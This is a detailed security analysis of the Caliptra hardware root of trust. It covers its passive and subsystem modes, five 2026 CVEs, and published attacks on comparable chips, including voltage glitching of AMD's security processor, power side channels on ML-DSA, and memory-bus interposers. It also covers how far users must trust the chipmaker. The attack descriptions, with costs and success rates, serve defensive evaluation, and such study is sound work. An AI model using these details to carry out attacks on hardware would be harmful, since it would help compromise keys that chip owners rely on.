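The company could use two of the statements of conformance to judge how much of the host its attestation covers. One must list the chip code and settings that the vendor counts as changeable and therefore measures into Caliptra. The other must list what survives a power-good reset, with the reasons.

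Integrators also have to replace seven kinds of basic circuit, including buffers and flip-flops, with equivalents for their factory's process, even though they are supposed to adopt the design as it is. Caliptra uses these circuits to build duplicate logic, so that it can detect a fault in one copy. But the software that turns RTL into a layout removes redundant logic to save space, so CHIPS Alliance has integrators mark the circuits to keep and then compare the result with the RTL. If they get this wrong, the finished chip may lack protections that appear in the public source code.

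Outside review of the shared code doesn't establish whether a vendor has integrated Caliptra properly. NCC Group (2023), a security consultancy, tested the open-source code on GitHub and consulted the RTL only where it needed to understand the hardware. That code doesn't include a vendor's clock circuits, bus or scan chains, which may differ in each new chip design.

### Is Caliptra really on a level with the host's security engine?

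CHIPS Alliance calls the trust levels of Caliptra and the host's security engine "not hierarchical", which fairly describes their roles in passive mode. The engine can't read keys from Caliptra's vault, and Caliptra can't issue commands to the engine.

In passive mode, the dependence between Caliptra and its host is almost entirely one-way. Caliptra can't start without the host's clock, memory and fuses, but the host can run without Caliptra unless the vendor chooses to halt the boot when Caliptra fails.

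How much this matters depends on which part of the host has failed. If a vendor meets all its obligations, fixed circuits or ROM code control the fuse values, security state and bus labels, and the clock comes from an oscillator on the die. Replaceable firmware can still submit measurements and send commands, but it can't change those inputs. "Not hierarchical" may be a reasonable description if an attacker controls only that firmware.

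Caliptra's independence from its host doesn't hold if the flaw is in the host's fixed hardware or ROM. Caliptra has no second source for any of the inputs in the table, so it has to trust the circuits that supply them. If an attacker controls those circuits, Caliptra and its host are a single failure domain.

Subsystem mode changes the ranking for firmware, because the MCU's firmware can't run until Caliptra approves it. It also brings several inputs inside the shared design. The subsystem includes the fuse controller and the lifecycle controller, which tracks whether the chip is in manufacturing or production. CHIPS Alliance requires vendors who want to use the Caliptra trademark to take both unchanged. Caliptra's hardware reads the secret fuses itself, and the security state comes from within the subsystem.

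The vendor still supplies the clock, power, noise source and memories. It must also supply the bus connecting Caliptra to the MCU and the fuse controller, so messages between parts of the subsystem travel over the vendor's circuits. Although the subsystem now sets the debug level, the vendor decides what each level makes accessible on the rest of the chip.

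## Can compromised firmware elsewhere on the chip defeat Caliptra?

Compromised firmware on the host chip can defeat Caliptra by giving it false information to sign or by exploiting a bug in Caliptra itself. False information works even if Caliptra has no flaws. In passive mode, a bug in the host's ROM is enough to falsify the record of what the chip booted. In August 2026, the Caliptra project disclosed a bug in Caliptra's own ROM. Compromised firmware on the companion microcontroller (MCU) could use it to run altered code inside Caliptra without changing the attestations.

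### The case for separation

Caliptra shares a die with its host but has its own processor core, so an attacker who fully controls the host's cores still can't run instructions on Caliptra's. CHIPS Alliance relies heavily on this separation when it compares Caliptra with the firmware-protection guidelines of NIST, the US standards agency. Under those guidelines, software on the main processor mustn't be able to tamper with a root of trust, change its code in memory, interfere with its working data or stop it from running. For all four requirements, CHIPS Alliance answers that Caliptra runs on a dedicated microcontroller that other components can't physically access. That answer is weakest for the last requirement, because the host supplies Caliptra's clock and can tie up its mailbox.

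The key vault limits the damage if an attacker gets code running on Caliptra's core. Firmware can use the identity keys but can't read them, so the attacker could sign false statements on that chip but couldn't copy the chip's identity to another machine.

Signature checks are meant to keep such code out. Caliptra's ROM makes them at every cold boot and every hitless update, and CHIPS Alliance describes them as a chain that starts in the fuses:

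1. The fuses hold a hash of the vendor's list of signing keys. The ROM hashes the list that arrives with the firmware and compares the two.
2. The ROM checks that the keys in use are on the list and that the vendor hasn't revoked them.
3. It checks four signatures on a short header. The vendor and the owner each sign once with ECDSA and once with a method designed to withstand quantum computers.
4. The header contains the hash of a table of contents, which in turn contains the hashes of the FMC and the Runtime. The ROM checks each of these hashes.

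Changing one byte of the firmware makes verification fail. During a hitless update, the ROM also requires the same signing keys as at the last cold boot. If a check fails, the ROM returns to its existing firmware.

Host firmware can still send Caliptra commands. The Runtime accepts more than 100 of them, according to MacDonald and colleagues, and the ROM specification lists 17 that the ROM accepts before any replaceable firmware loads. Caliptra has to handle each one safely even when the sender is hostile.

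### False measurements

Suppose Caliptra is in passive mode and the host's ROM has a bug that lets an attacker run code before the ROM has measured the first replaceable firmware. The attacker's code gives Caliptra the hash of the approved version, then starts an altered version. The altered firmware loads the next stage, so the attacker can supply false hashes for everything that follows. Caliptra signs these hashes with a genuine key, so the company with the split model key releases a share to a compromised chip.

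Caliptra has worked as designed here. CHIPS Alliance makes it responsible for detecting corruption only in its own firmware. For the rest of the chip, it provides measurement and identity services that the vendor can use to build corruption detection. A discrete security chip has the same limitation if it records whatever hash the host sends.

An attacker who takes over after the hashes are recorded can't alter them. If someone breaks into the operating system an hour after boot, the boot record stays accurate but doesn't show the break-in.

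The chip's identity also survives, because the identity keys come from the UDS. An attacker can make the chip misreport its firmware but can't make it pass for a different chip. Once a host ROM bug becomes public, the company can therefore refuse to send shares to any chip with the flawed ROM, provided the vendor can say which chips have it. The company would have to refuse the uncompromised ones too, since their attestations look the same.

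Subsystem mode reduces this problem because Caliptra itself hashes the MCU's firmware. But the MCU's ROM runs before that. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK*, this ROM sends the non-secret fuse values to Caliptra, sets up the interface through which firmware arrives, and can do other early vendor-specific work. A bug in the ROM could falsify the measurements it has to deposit, which cover settings such as clock programming and any patches stored in fuses. Caliptra's hash of the MCU's firmware is also useful only if the ROM then hands control to that firmware.

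### Five flaws in Caliptra itself

Between June and August 2026, the Caliptra project published five flaws as CVEs, numbered entries in a public catalogue of security flaws. The project scored their severity itself, on a standard scale from 0 to 10. Other bugs are also known. MacDonald and colleagues tested their bug-finding tool against 34 that developers had already fixed in Caliptra's core firmware.

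| CVE | What goes wrong | Affected versions | Severity | What the attacker must already have | In the ROM? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026-5818 | New MCU firmware can get past Caliptra's check | Runtime 2.0.0–2.0.1 and 2.1.0 | 7.2 (high) | High privileges | No |
| 2026-7328 | Some commands accept unchecked memory addresses | Runtime 2.1.0 | 6.8 (medium) | Local access with some privileges | No |
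| 2026-11835 | Caliptra's firmware can change between the check and loading | ROM 2.1.0–2.1.1 | 5.6 (medium) | Control of the MCU's firmware, with access to unprotected memory that Caliptra can also reach | Yes |
| 2026-6458 | An integrity check leaves out the start of an encrypted message | Runtime 2.0.0–2.0.1 and 2.1.0 | 5.1 (medium) | Low privileges | No |
| 2026-11836 | Permission to debug one chip also works on another | ROM 2.0.0–2.0.2 and 2.1.0–2.1.1; firmware 2.0.0–2.0.1 and 2.1.0 | 1.8 (low) | Access to the service that signs debug permissions | Yes, and in replaceable firmware |

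#### The flaw that attestation doesn't reveal

CVE-2026-11835 matters most for the split key, despite its middling severity score. During a hitless update, Caliptra's ROM checks a new firmware image and then loads it into Caliptra's instruction memory. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, the ROM doesn't check that the image is at the address the chip's designers reserved for it. If compromised MCU firmware can write to the memory holding the image, an attacker can change the image after the check, and Caliptra runs the altered code.

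The flaw appears to be a side effect of a recent change. CHIPS Alliance lists an "External Staging Area" as new in version 2.1, which also cut the mailbox to 16 KiB in subsystem mode. The keys and signatures at the front of a firmware image take up 16,588 bytes, 204 more than that mailbox can hold, so the image has to be held temporarily somewhere else. In version 2.0, it was held in the mailbox's own memory, which Caliptra locks during the download.

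The Runtime alias certificate would normally contain the altered code's hash, but with this flaw, attestations still contain the hash of the image that passed the check. The update log doesn't help the company either, because the Runtime copies the cumulative register into the leaf certificate, and the attacker has altered the Runtime. All six of the company's checks could therefore succeed.

Some protection remains after code is altered. The identity keys stay in the vault, and the next cold boot removes the altered code because the ROM reloads and rechecks the firmware.

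Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026), a copy of the CVE record, lists ROM version 2.1.2 as unaffected. That helps only chips made with the new version, because nobody can patch the ROM in a finished chip. A vendor with affected chips can make the flaw harder to exploit by fixing bugs in its MCU firmware and blocking old versions of that firmware. A chip may not be exposed at all if its bus prevents Caliptra from accessing unprotected memory.

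The project assumed no harm to any system beyond Caliptra when it set its score. That seems too optimistic, because attestation exists to inform decisions made elsewhere. If a false attestation leads the company to release a key share, the most serious harm is to the company.

#### The other four

CVE-2026-5818 has the highest score. The Runtime mishandles the result of a function, so a hitless update can install MCU firmware without a valid check. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026) credits NVIDIA's offensive security team with finding it and lists Runtime versions 2.0.2 and 2.1.1 as unaffected. Vendors can fix this flaw with an ordinary update. An attacker needs control of the MCU to exploit the ROM flaw, so until vendors update, CVE-2026-5818 makes the ROM flaw more dangerous by weakening the check that should keep unapproved code off the MCU.

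In CVE-2026-7328, three Runtime commands accept memory addresses from the caller without verifying them. An attacker can use these commands to stop Caliptra from working. Any wider effect depends on how the vendor has integrated Caliptra, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-7328* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws. MacDonald and colleagues, apparently describing the same flaw, say it could also allow arbitrary direct memory access. A component that can't reach some part of memory might then get Caliptra to read or write there.

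CVE-2026-6458 affects AES-GCM, which encrypts a message and produces a tag for detecting changes to it. OSV's *CVE-2026-6458* (2026) attributes the flaw to a missing step when software encrypts a message in pieces and supplies no additional data for the tag to cover. The tag then leaves out the first batch of encrypted data, so someone could alter that batch unnoticed. The flaw doesn't affect Caliptra's attestation keys, but it could matter if the host uses this function to protect messages or stored data.

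CVE-2026-11836 is the least serious flaw. Vendors can open a production chip for debugging by signing a token for that device, but Caliptra accepts a token issued for a different device. NVD's *CVE-2026-11836* (2026) describes the effect as limited to chips that already share the same debugging authority, and a random challenge still prevents anyone from reusing an old token.

### Is subsystem mode worth the extra risk?

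Four of the five flaws concern subsystem mode. The published descriptions of CVE-2026-7328, CVE-2026-11835 and CVE-2026-11836 mention that mode, and CVE-2026-5818 involves checking the MCU's firmware, which Caliptra does only in subsystem mode. The description of the fifth, the encryption flaw, doesn't mention either mode.

Five flaws are too few to establish a rate. Subsystem mode is also new in version 2.0, and none of the five affects an earlier version, so it's hard to separate the effects of new code from those of a riskier design. But at least two of the flaws do come from the design. CVE-2026-7328 and CVE-2026-11835 both involve Caliptra reading or writing memory elsewhere on the chip, which it does much more in subsystem mode.

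The MCU also adds more code to attack. MacDonald and colleagues scanned about 12,800 lines of code for its ROM and communication protocols, slightly more than the 12,500 lines in Caliptra's Runtime. That count excludes any firmware each vendor adds to the MCU.

In return, Caliptra can stop unapproved firmware from starting, whereas in passive mode it can only record what the host reports. The table shows what an attacker gains by compromising different pieces of code.

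| Compromised code | Passive mode | Subsystem mode |
|---|---|---|
| The ROM that boots the host (the MCU's ROM in subsystem mode) | Can falsify the whole record of host firmware | Can falsify its own early reports, and may not run the MCU firmware that Caliptra approved |
| MCU firmware | Not involved | Can run later firmware that differs from what Caliptra hashed, unless the vendor's circuits prevent it; with ROM 2.1.0–2.1.1, may be able to alter Caliptra's own firmware |
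| Caliptra's Runtime | Can sign false records, but can't control the host | Can also approve malicious firmware for the rest of the chip |

The last row shows the main drawback of giving Caliptra more control. In passive mode, a compromised Caliptra can misreport the host's firmware but can't replace it. In subsystem mode, an attacker who takes over Caliptra can then take over the host.

Subsystem mode is probably still better for the company if the chip has fixed versions of both the ROM and the Runtime, because it strengthens the company's weakest evidence, the record of the host's firmware. If the chip has ROM 2.1.0 or 2.1.1 and the vendor's design doesn't block CVE-2026-11835, much of that advantage disappears, because Caliptra's report is then only as trustworthy as the MCU's firmware, which the report is supposed to check.

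CHIPS Alliance recognises the danger of taking addresses from the MCU. For hitless updates of the MCU's own firmware, it recommends, but does not require, putting the staging address in the signed manifest instead. The recommendation covers a different update from the one in CVE-2026-11835.

### Earlier security processors on shared silicon

Apple and Intel put separate security processors inside larger chips years before Caliptra, and researchers have since found flaws in boot ROMs either inside those processors or elsewhere on the chips.

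Since 2013, the iPhone's main chip has included the Secure Enclave, a processor that protects the keys to the user's data and has its own boot ROM. In September 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX released checkm8, an exploit for a bug in the main processor's boot ROM. It worked over USB on models from the iPhone 4s to the iPhone X, and Apple couldn't patch the ROM in phones it had already sold.

Some of those phones had an enclave and some didn't. axi0mX told Ars Technica that on older models without one, such as the iPhone 5, an attacker might reach the user's data without the passcode. On newer models, compromising the ROM with checkm8 gave an attacker control of the main processor but not of the enclave, a separate processor that still protected its secrets, so the attacker still needed the passcode.

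In July 2020, about ten months after checkm8 made the main processor's ROM publicly exploitable, the Chinese research group Pangu presented an attack on the enclave's own secure boot. The developers of checkra1n, a jailbreaking tool based on checkm8, then combined the two exploits. They reported taking control of the enclave on the iPhone 7's generation of chips and turning off a protection that Apple had added against phones booted with checkm8. Control of the main processor's boot was part of this attack. The enclave runs from a reserved region of the phone's main memory, and public accounts trace the flaw Pangu exploited to the way the hardware protected that region.

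The enclave's success in 2019 applies only partly to the split key. The iPhone's data was unreadable without keys that the enclave protected. Caliptra protects its own identity keys in a similar way, but the company's share of the split key is in a TEE on the host. If an attacker compromises the host and its TEE after the company has released the share, even an intact Caliptra can't protect the share.

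Intel's management engine is a less encouraging precedent. It is a small computer inside the chipset, which on most PCs is a separate chip from the main processor. In May 2019, Intel disclosed a flaw in the engine, CVE-2019-0090, that it said required physical access to exploit. In March 2020, Mark Ermolov of the security company Positive Technologies traced the flaw to the engine's boot ROM. For a short time during startup, the ROM left the engine's memory open to other components in the chipset, so one of them could take over the engine before it loaded any replaceable firmware.

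Intel's patch closed one route of attack, through a neighbouring component called the sensor hub, but couldn't change the ROM. Ermolov thought other routes probably existed and that some might not need physical access. The flaw affected every Intel chipset then available except the newest generation.

Ermolov also warned that Intel used one key to protect secrets across a whole generation of chipsets. Anyone who extracted it might be able to forge the identities of many machines. To account for this danger in Caliptra, CHIPS Alliance assumes that any key built into the RTL, which every chip of that design shares, has little value and will eventually have none. Caliptra's identity keys are different on every chip.

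In Intel's flaw, Pangu's attack and CVE-2026-11835, other parts of the chip could reach or influence memory that the security processor depended on. A separate core didn't prevent any of them. A company deciding how far to trust a chip should ask the vendor which components can write to the memory from which Caliptra loads its firmware, and when the chip closes off that access.

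## Can a physical attack reach Caliptra and its host together?

A physical attacker can reach both Caliptra and its host because they are on the same piece of silicon. But the attacker may need to reach only the host to steal the company's key share, because the host's TEE holds the share once the company has released it.

Physical attackers who don't want to open the chip mainly use fault injection and side channels. A processor gives correct results only while its voltage, clock and temperature stay within certain limits. In a fault-injection attack, also called glitching, the attacker briefly pushes the chip outside those limits, perhaps with a drop in voltage or an electromagnetic pulse. The processor may then skip an instruction or get a comparison wrong. If the comparison was part of a signature check, the chip may run firmware it should have rejected.

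A side-channel attacker measures the chip without disturbing it. Circuits use power when bits switch between 0 and 1, so a chip's power use depends slightly on the data it is handling. One recording of the power, or trace, reveals very little. With thousands of traces, an attacker can guess the value of a small piece of a key, predict the power use each guess would produce if correct, and see which prediction best fits the traces. Electromagnetic signals and the time a calculation takes can leak secrets similarly.

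Because Caliptra shares a die with its host, a disturbance on a shared supply line or clock can affect Caliptra and parts of the host at once, and anyone with physical access to one has access to the other. Sharing a die also has advantages, since the host's activity obscures Caliptra's power use and the connection between them has no exposed wires.

### Which physical attacks are in scope?

CHIPS Alliance is most concerned about an attacker in the supply chain, who has "essentially unlimited time" to attack a chip before it reaches its owner. If the attacker extracts a secret without damaging the chip, the owner will install the chip as normal, and the attacker can impersonate it later. CHIPS Alliance therefore wants chipmakers to shield the fuses so well that no one can read them without destroying the chip. The secret is then much less useful, because the attacker would also have to slip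 a counterfeit into the supply chain.

CHIPS Alliance is less worried about side channels. Caliptra is such a small part of a large chip that an attacker would have to pick out its signal from everything else the chip is doing. CHIPS Alliance concludes that vendors need to protect only against "extremely resourceful attackers", and suggests having Caliptra process decoy values to make the attacker's measurements harder to interpret.

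That argument doesn't apply to glitching, since an attacker doesn't need a clear signal from a circuit to disturb it. The *Secure Hardware Design Guidelines* for OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust, are more pessimistic. They tell engineers to assume at first that an attacker can glitch any point in the circuit, and list added noise as only one of several defences against side channels.

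CHIPS Alliance leaves protections in the physical layout to the chipmaker, so two chips with identical Caliptra code could differ considerably in how well they resist a physical attack.

### How AMD's security processor fell

CHIPS Alliance cites an attack on the AMD Secure Processor, which, like Caliptra, is a small block inside a large chip. It has its own ARM core and memory, starts before the main cores, and manages the keys for SEV, AMD's TEE. Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, glitched its supply voltage with a $30 microcontroller board and a $12 flash programmer. This made the boot ROM accept their own signing key, so they could run any firmware on the security processor.

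The attack worked on server chips from Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3, the three AMD generations that supported SEV at the time. On the Zen 3 chip, only about one attempt in 800 succeeded, even with well-chosen settings. But each attempt took about three seconds, and the average time to succeed ranged from 13.5 minutes on Zen 1 to 46.5 minutes on Zen 3. Preparing the Zen 3 machine took less than four hours, and the board is small enough to fit inside a server's case, so a cloud company's maintenance staff could plausibly carry out the attack.

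An attacker who controls the security processor can decrypt the memory of the virtual machines that SEV protects. Buhren and Krachenfels also extracted the chips' attestation keys, which is worse in one respect, because a thief can use them without going near the target. If the company with the split model key accepts any genuine AMD chip, an attacker could buy one, extract its keys and collect AMD's share over the network. AMD had tied its newer attestation keys to firmware versions so an update would make a stolen key obsolete. But on the Zen 3 chip, the researchers extracted secrets that let them compute the key for every version.

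The company would be safer if it accepted only particular chips. CHIPS Alliance recommends that owners keep a list of their own chips' LDevID certificates, or revoke a certificate authority above them when a key is stolen. With such a list, an attacker has to extract keys from a listed chip.

In *faulTPM*, Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of glitch on AMD's desktop and laptop chips, whose security processor also runs a firmware Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The TPM can release a PC's disk-encryption key if the machine has booted properly. With about $195 of equipment and two to three hours of access, an attacker could recover everything the TPM stored and unlock a disk that Microsoft's BitLocker encryption protected with the TPM alone. If the user had also set a PIN, the disk's security depended entirely on the strength of that PIN.

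On AMD's server chips, the security processor and the main cores have separate power supply lines, each with its own voltage regulator, so in these attacks the researchers could disturb the security processor without disturbing the cores. A separate line therefore doesn't protect a root of trust if the attacker can reach that line too.

However, separate supply lines could help detect voltage glitches. Buhren and Krachenfels point to an NVIDIA patent in which circuits on different supply lines monitor one another and raise an alarm if a voltage drops. They consider this promising but warn that it might miss some glitches. Electromagnetic pulses can also cause faults without changing the supply voltage.

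### Would Caliptra have resisted the same attack?

Caliptra should limit the damage from a single glitch better than AMD's design did. Its ROM erases the UDS before any replaceable firmware starts, whereas AMD's ROM passed secrets to the next stage. Caliptra's identity keys also depend on a hash of the firmware, while AMD's depended on a version number, which an attacker could set to the highest value in firmware they had signed.

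If a glitch makes Caliptra load altered firmware, the hash in the attestation still reveals the change. Stored data may be less safe, because the key ladder that protects it depends on the firmware's version number.

Passive mode gives the host some of the same protection. If a glitch makes the host's ROM accept altered firmware, the ROM still stores that firmware's hash in Caliptra before running it. An attacker who wants a clean attestation would normally need a second fault in the same boot to keep the true hash out of the record.

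The success rate on AMD's Zen 3 chip gives a rough idea of how much harder that is. In the final round of tests, 6 of 4,653 attempts succeeded, so p ≈ 0.0013. If both faults have this chance of success and are independent, and each attempt takes 3.14 seconds, the expected times are:

- one fault: 1/p ≈ 780 attempts, or about 41 minutes;
- two faults in one boot: 1/p² ≈ 600,000 attempts, or about 22 days.

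Three weeks might deter a technician who has to return the server by morning, but not someone in the supply chain with unlimited time. The real figure could be much higher or lower. Caliptra's code repeats critical decisions, which should make each fault less likely to succeed. But if one fault gave the attacker full control of the ROM, they wouldn't need a second fault.

NCC Group's audit of Caliptra included its fault-injection countermeasures. The auditors found 26 vulnerabilities in total, which the Caliptra team addressed before the report came out. A code review can confirm that the software repeats a check, but it can't show how a finished chip behaves when its voltage drops.

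In *Why “Adams Bridge” Leaks*, Saarinen (2025) described a weakness that a glitch might exploit in Adams Bridge, the engine that makes and checks Caliptra's ML-DSA signatures. After rejecting certain malformed signatures, the engine returned a result that firmware could treat as a match. The developers had added a firmware check for this case in March 2025, but Saarinen argued that a glitch could skip it. Nobody had tested the idea then, because the firmware wasn't finished. Caliptra's ROM also checks ECDSA signatures, so an attacker would have to defeat those too.

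### Can an attacker read Caliptra's keys from its power use?

Researchers have recovered parts of an ML-DSA secret key from an early version of Adams Bridge, but not from the version with countermeasures. According to *The 1-Bit Barrier is Universal* (2026), Caliptra 2.0 contains the first generation of the engine, which handles only ML-DSA, and Caliptra 2.1 contains Adams Bridge 2.0.

In *Efficient CPA Attack on Hardware Implementation of ML-DSA*, Karabulut and Azarderakhsh attacked the October 2024 version of the code, in which the developers had not yet protected the targeted step. They used an FPGA, a chip that engineers can configure to behave like almost any circuit. With 10,000 traces, they recovered secret-key coefficients with a 99.99% success rate. Earlier attacks on the same step in other hardware had needed at least 66,000 traces.

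The developers have since added masking, which splits a secret value into random shares so that the power used to handle any one share reveals nothing about the value. This works like splitting the company's key, but inside a single circuit. *Drop-In Masked Modular Reduction for ML-DSA* (Karabulut and Azarderakhsh, 2026) puts the overhead of masking in Caliptra's ML-DSA engine at about six times the area, and proposes a method that uses less silicon. Adams Bridge masks only part of the signing calculation and shuffles the order of other operations.

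Researchers disagree about how well this works. They usually test for leaks by comparing traces made with a fixed secret to those made with random secrets. If the two sets differ statistically, the circuit is leaking something, though not necessarily enough to recover a key.

The engine's designers, Bisheh-Niasar, Karabulut and colleagues, reported no first-order leakage in its critical parts with up to a million traces (*Adams Bridge Accelerator*, 2026). First-order leakage is the simplest kind, visible at individual moments without combining several measurements. Saarinen simulated the engine's May 2025 version and found strong leakage early in signing, when the hardware unpacks the secret key without masking it.

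Iskander and Kirah (2026), in *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware*, also found leakage in a simulation. In earlier versions of the paper, they reported that the masked circuit passed, but it failed once they corrected the test. The failure doesn't show that the masking itself is faulty, because their measurements included an unmasked stage. They also found that the shuffling allows only 64 possible orders per layer of the calculation, compared with about 2²⁹⁶ for a full shuffle.

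Neither Saarinen nor Iskander and Kirah recovered a key from the hardware. Their results don't necessarily contradict the designers' results, because the designers reported on the critical parts and Saarinen's strongest leak came from a step they had left unmasked. lowRISC, the non-profit company behind OpenTitan, has shown that more thorough protection is possible by developing an ML-DSA implementation with first-order protection throughout. It uses software and a masking accelerator that lowRISC's engineers formally verified.

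These experiments also don't test CHIPS Alliance's argument about noise, because neither an FPGA nor a simulation has a large, busy processor around the engine. As a rule of thumb, the number of traces an attacker needs grows with the square of the noise:

traces needed ∝ (noise / signal)²

Ten times as much noise would therefore raise the number of traces needed from 10,000 to a million. Saarinen gives an average of 139,150 clock cycles per signature, or about 0.35 milliseconds at 400 MHz, so a million signatures would take about six minutes, plus the time to request them. An attacker who also controls the host's software might be able to reduce the noise by keeping the rest of the chip idle. Noise makes the attack slower and more expensive, but a patient attacker may be able to overcome it.

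How often Caliptra uses each key may matter more. The IDevID key signs one certificate per cold boot, normally for the same LDevID key, which gives an attacker little new data to compare. The Runtime alias key is a better target because it signs leaf certificates, whose contents the host can influence. A thief with that key could forge records of the host's firmware. But CHIPS Alliance requires both an ECDSA and an ML-DSA signature on Caliptra's certificates, so the company can guard against the theft of one key by checking both signatures.

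### Attacks on the memory bus

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on the off-chip connection between a server's processor and its memory. According to an account quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), Battering RAM and WireTap worked only with older DDR4 memory, but TEE.fail works with DDR5 and defeats the latest TEEs from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA.

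A TEE.fail attacker places a small device between a memory module and its slot, and must also control the operating system's kernel. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment costs less than $1,000. These TEEs encrypt data deterministically before sending it to memory, so the same data at the same address always looks the same once encrypted. CyberInsider described how the researchers could use these repeated patterns to extract cryptographic keys and undermine attestation. AMD doesn't plan a fix. Its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) puts physical attacks outside what SEV-SNP, the current version of its TEE, protects against.

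These attacks would not have exposed keys that never leave the die. Intel's TEEs sign attestations using software that keeps its data in main memory, so the attacks could reach the signing keys. Caliptra's identity keys stay in its on-die vault, and its working memory is on the die too.

The company's share would still be at risk, because the TEE keeps it in main memory. Caliptra's attestation could be accurate even then, since it covers the chip's firmware and settings but not what is plugged into a memory slot. CHIPS Alliance counts non-invasive physical attacks as in scope for Caliptra, but once the company releases the share, the share's safety depends on the TEE's narrower guarantees.

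On-die keys would still limit how far such an attack could spread. An attacker who steals an attestation key can pose as a genuine machine from anywhere, so keeping the key out of reach means they need a device in each machine they want to read. To get this benefit, a vendor has to base the TEE's own attestation on a key inside Caliptra or on another key that never enters main memory.

### Is a separate chip safer?

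A separate chip is safer against faults aimed at the host because it has its own die and can have its own clock and power supply. However, it is more exposed to someone tapping the circuit board.

Discrete and firmware TPMs show the trade-off. Jacob and colleagues point out that discrete TPMs resist tampering, but the bus connecting them to the processor doesn't. Earlier researchers had eavesdropped on that bus with fairly cheap equipment and bypassed the TPM's protections by interfering with the messages. Firmware TPMs have no such bus, but *faulTPM* showed that compromising the security processor that runs them compromises them too. Microsoft recommends adding a PIN to guard against bus tapping, but a PIN isn't much help for a server that has to restart unattended.

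OpenTitan's first chip design was a discrete root of trust. lowRISC assumes an attacker has direct physical access to the device, and OpenTitan includes countermeasures against faults and side channels. A discrete chip needs these countermeasures more than an embedded one because it has no large processor around it to hide its power use.

The root could also have its own die inside the host's package. An attacker would then have to open the package to tap the link between the dies, and the root could still have a separate clock and power supply. The published attacks described here all involve the other two placements, so the middle column of the table is based on reasoning alone.

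| Attack | Same die | Separate die in one package | Separate chip on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage or clock glitch | Can affect the root, the host or both | Can affect one alone if supplies and clocks are separate | Can affect one alone if supplies and clocks are separate |
| Electromagnetic pulse | May affect both, depending on aim | May affect both, but less easily | Normally affects one |
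| Measuring the root's power use | Host activity adds noise | Less noise if the supply is separate | Little noise from the host |
| Timing the root's responses | Placement gives no protection | Placement gives no protection | Placement gives no protection |
| Tapping the link between root and host | Attacker must open the package | Attacker must open the package | Possible on the circuit board |
| Tapping main memory | Exposes the share, but not keys kept inside the root | Exposes the share, but not keys kept inside the root | Exposes the share, but not keys kept inside the root |

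Timing attacks have worked on both firmware and discrete TPMs. Jacob and colleagues cite a study which found that the time Intel's firmware TPM and a discrete TPM from STMicroelectronics took to sign depended on the secret key. Both companies fixed the problem with firmware updates.

A vendor can protect a discrete chip's bus by encrypting and authenticating the messages, but then the host needs its own secret key, stored safely on its die. Caliptra could hold that key, and CHIPS Alliance lists authentication to a discrete TPM among Caliptra's intended uses. Someone tapping the board would then need Caliptra's key to imitate the host. A glitch that defeated Caliptra wouldn't by itself reveal the secrets stored in the discrete chip, but it could let the attacker imitate the host and ask the discrete chip to release them.

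## What must users take on the chipmaker's word?

Users have to trust that the chipmaker certifies only genuine chips, keeps no copies of those chips' secrets and builds the circuits that Caliptra's public code describes. They can check Caliptra's own firmware fairly well without the chipmaker's help, but they have no practical way to check the silicon of a chip they intend to use.

An attacker with a glitching board has to work on one chip at a time. A dishonest chipmaker, or a government that can compel it, can prepare an attack before the chips leave the factory or forge an identity without touching a chip. A thief who breaks into the chipmaker's systems usually has fewer options, because they can use stolen keys immediately but can't add circuits to chips that already exist.

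### The vendor's powers

| What the vendor controls | Can it forge identities? | Can it alter firmware? | Can it hide circuits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDS seed | Yes, together with the obfuscation key | No | No |
| Obfuscation key, which unscrambles the seed | Yes, together with the seed | No | No |
| Certificate authority | Yes, even for chips that don't exist | No | No |
| Firmware-signing keys | No | Yes, but the hashes in the attestation change | No |
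| Physical layout | Yes, by leaking keys | Yes, by changing the ROM or skipping its checks | Yes |

#### The secret in each chip

Anyone who knows a chip's UDS can imitate the chip from another computer. Later keys in the chain also depend on firmware hashes and settings, which are mostly public or easy to guess, and on the owner's field entropy. If the owner hasn't added any, an attacker with the UDS can compute the keys for a chip running any approved firmware.

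In passive mode, the vendor generates the 512-bit seed outside Caliptra, possibly in a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device for storing keys), and burns it into the fuses. A dishonest vendor can keep a list of the seeds, or burn the same seed into several chips, which then share an identity.

In subsystem mode, the chip can instead generate the seed itself. According to CHIPS Alliance, factory equipment requests a seed through the debugging port. Caliptra's ROM then confirms that the chip is still in its manufacturing state, takes 512 bits from Caliptra's own random-number generator and sends them to the fuse controller. This is safer because no outside machine needs to know the seed. But the vendor built the noise source and the bus that carries the seed, so a hostile vendor could still predict or copy it.

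The vendor also chooses the 256-bit obfuscation key and can give every chip of one design the same key. In that case, CHIPS Alliance calls for engineers to insert the key just before the design goes to the factory, so that few people see the key. Each vendor decides whether to change the key when it revises the chip.

The other option is a physically unclonable function, or PUF, a circuit whose output depends on tiny random differences between chips. Each chip then has its own key, which the vendor never chose and can't look up in a design file. CHIPS Alliance prefers this option.

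Scrambling protects a chip from someone who has only the seeds or only the shared key, such as a factory worker who copies the seeds. It does not protect against a vendor that has kept the seeds and knows the shared key. The foundry also receives the shared key, because the key is part of the chip layout. With a PUF, a dishonest vendor would have to extract each chip's key, which it could do only by breaking its own design rules.

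#### The certificate authority

A vendor could forge an identity without a seed. It could generate a key on an ordinary computer and sign a certificate for that key, instead of signing the request that comes from Caliptra's ROM in the factory. The computer could then issue the rest of the certificates, with the hashes of approved firmware in them. All six of the company's checks would succeed, and the company would send a key share to the computer as if it were a real chip.

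In Caliptra 1.0, an outsider with access to the connection between the chip and the certificate authority could also replace the chip's request with their own. Version 2.0 authenticates requests with a secret key, which the vendor also chooses and builds into every chip of the design. This helps an honest vendor secure its factory, but because the vendor has the key, it doesn't prevent a dishonest vendor from forging requests.

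CHIPS Alliance strongly advises vendors to have policies against duplicate seeds and spurious certificates. The evidence it asks for is another statement of conformance.

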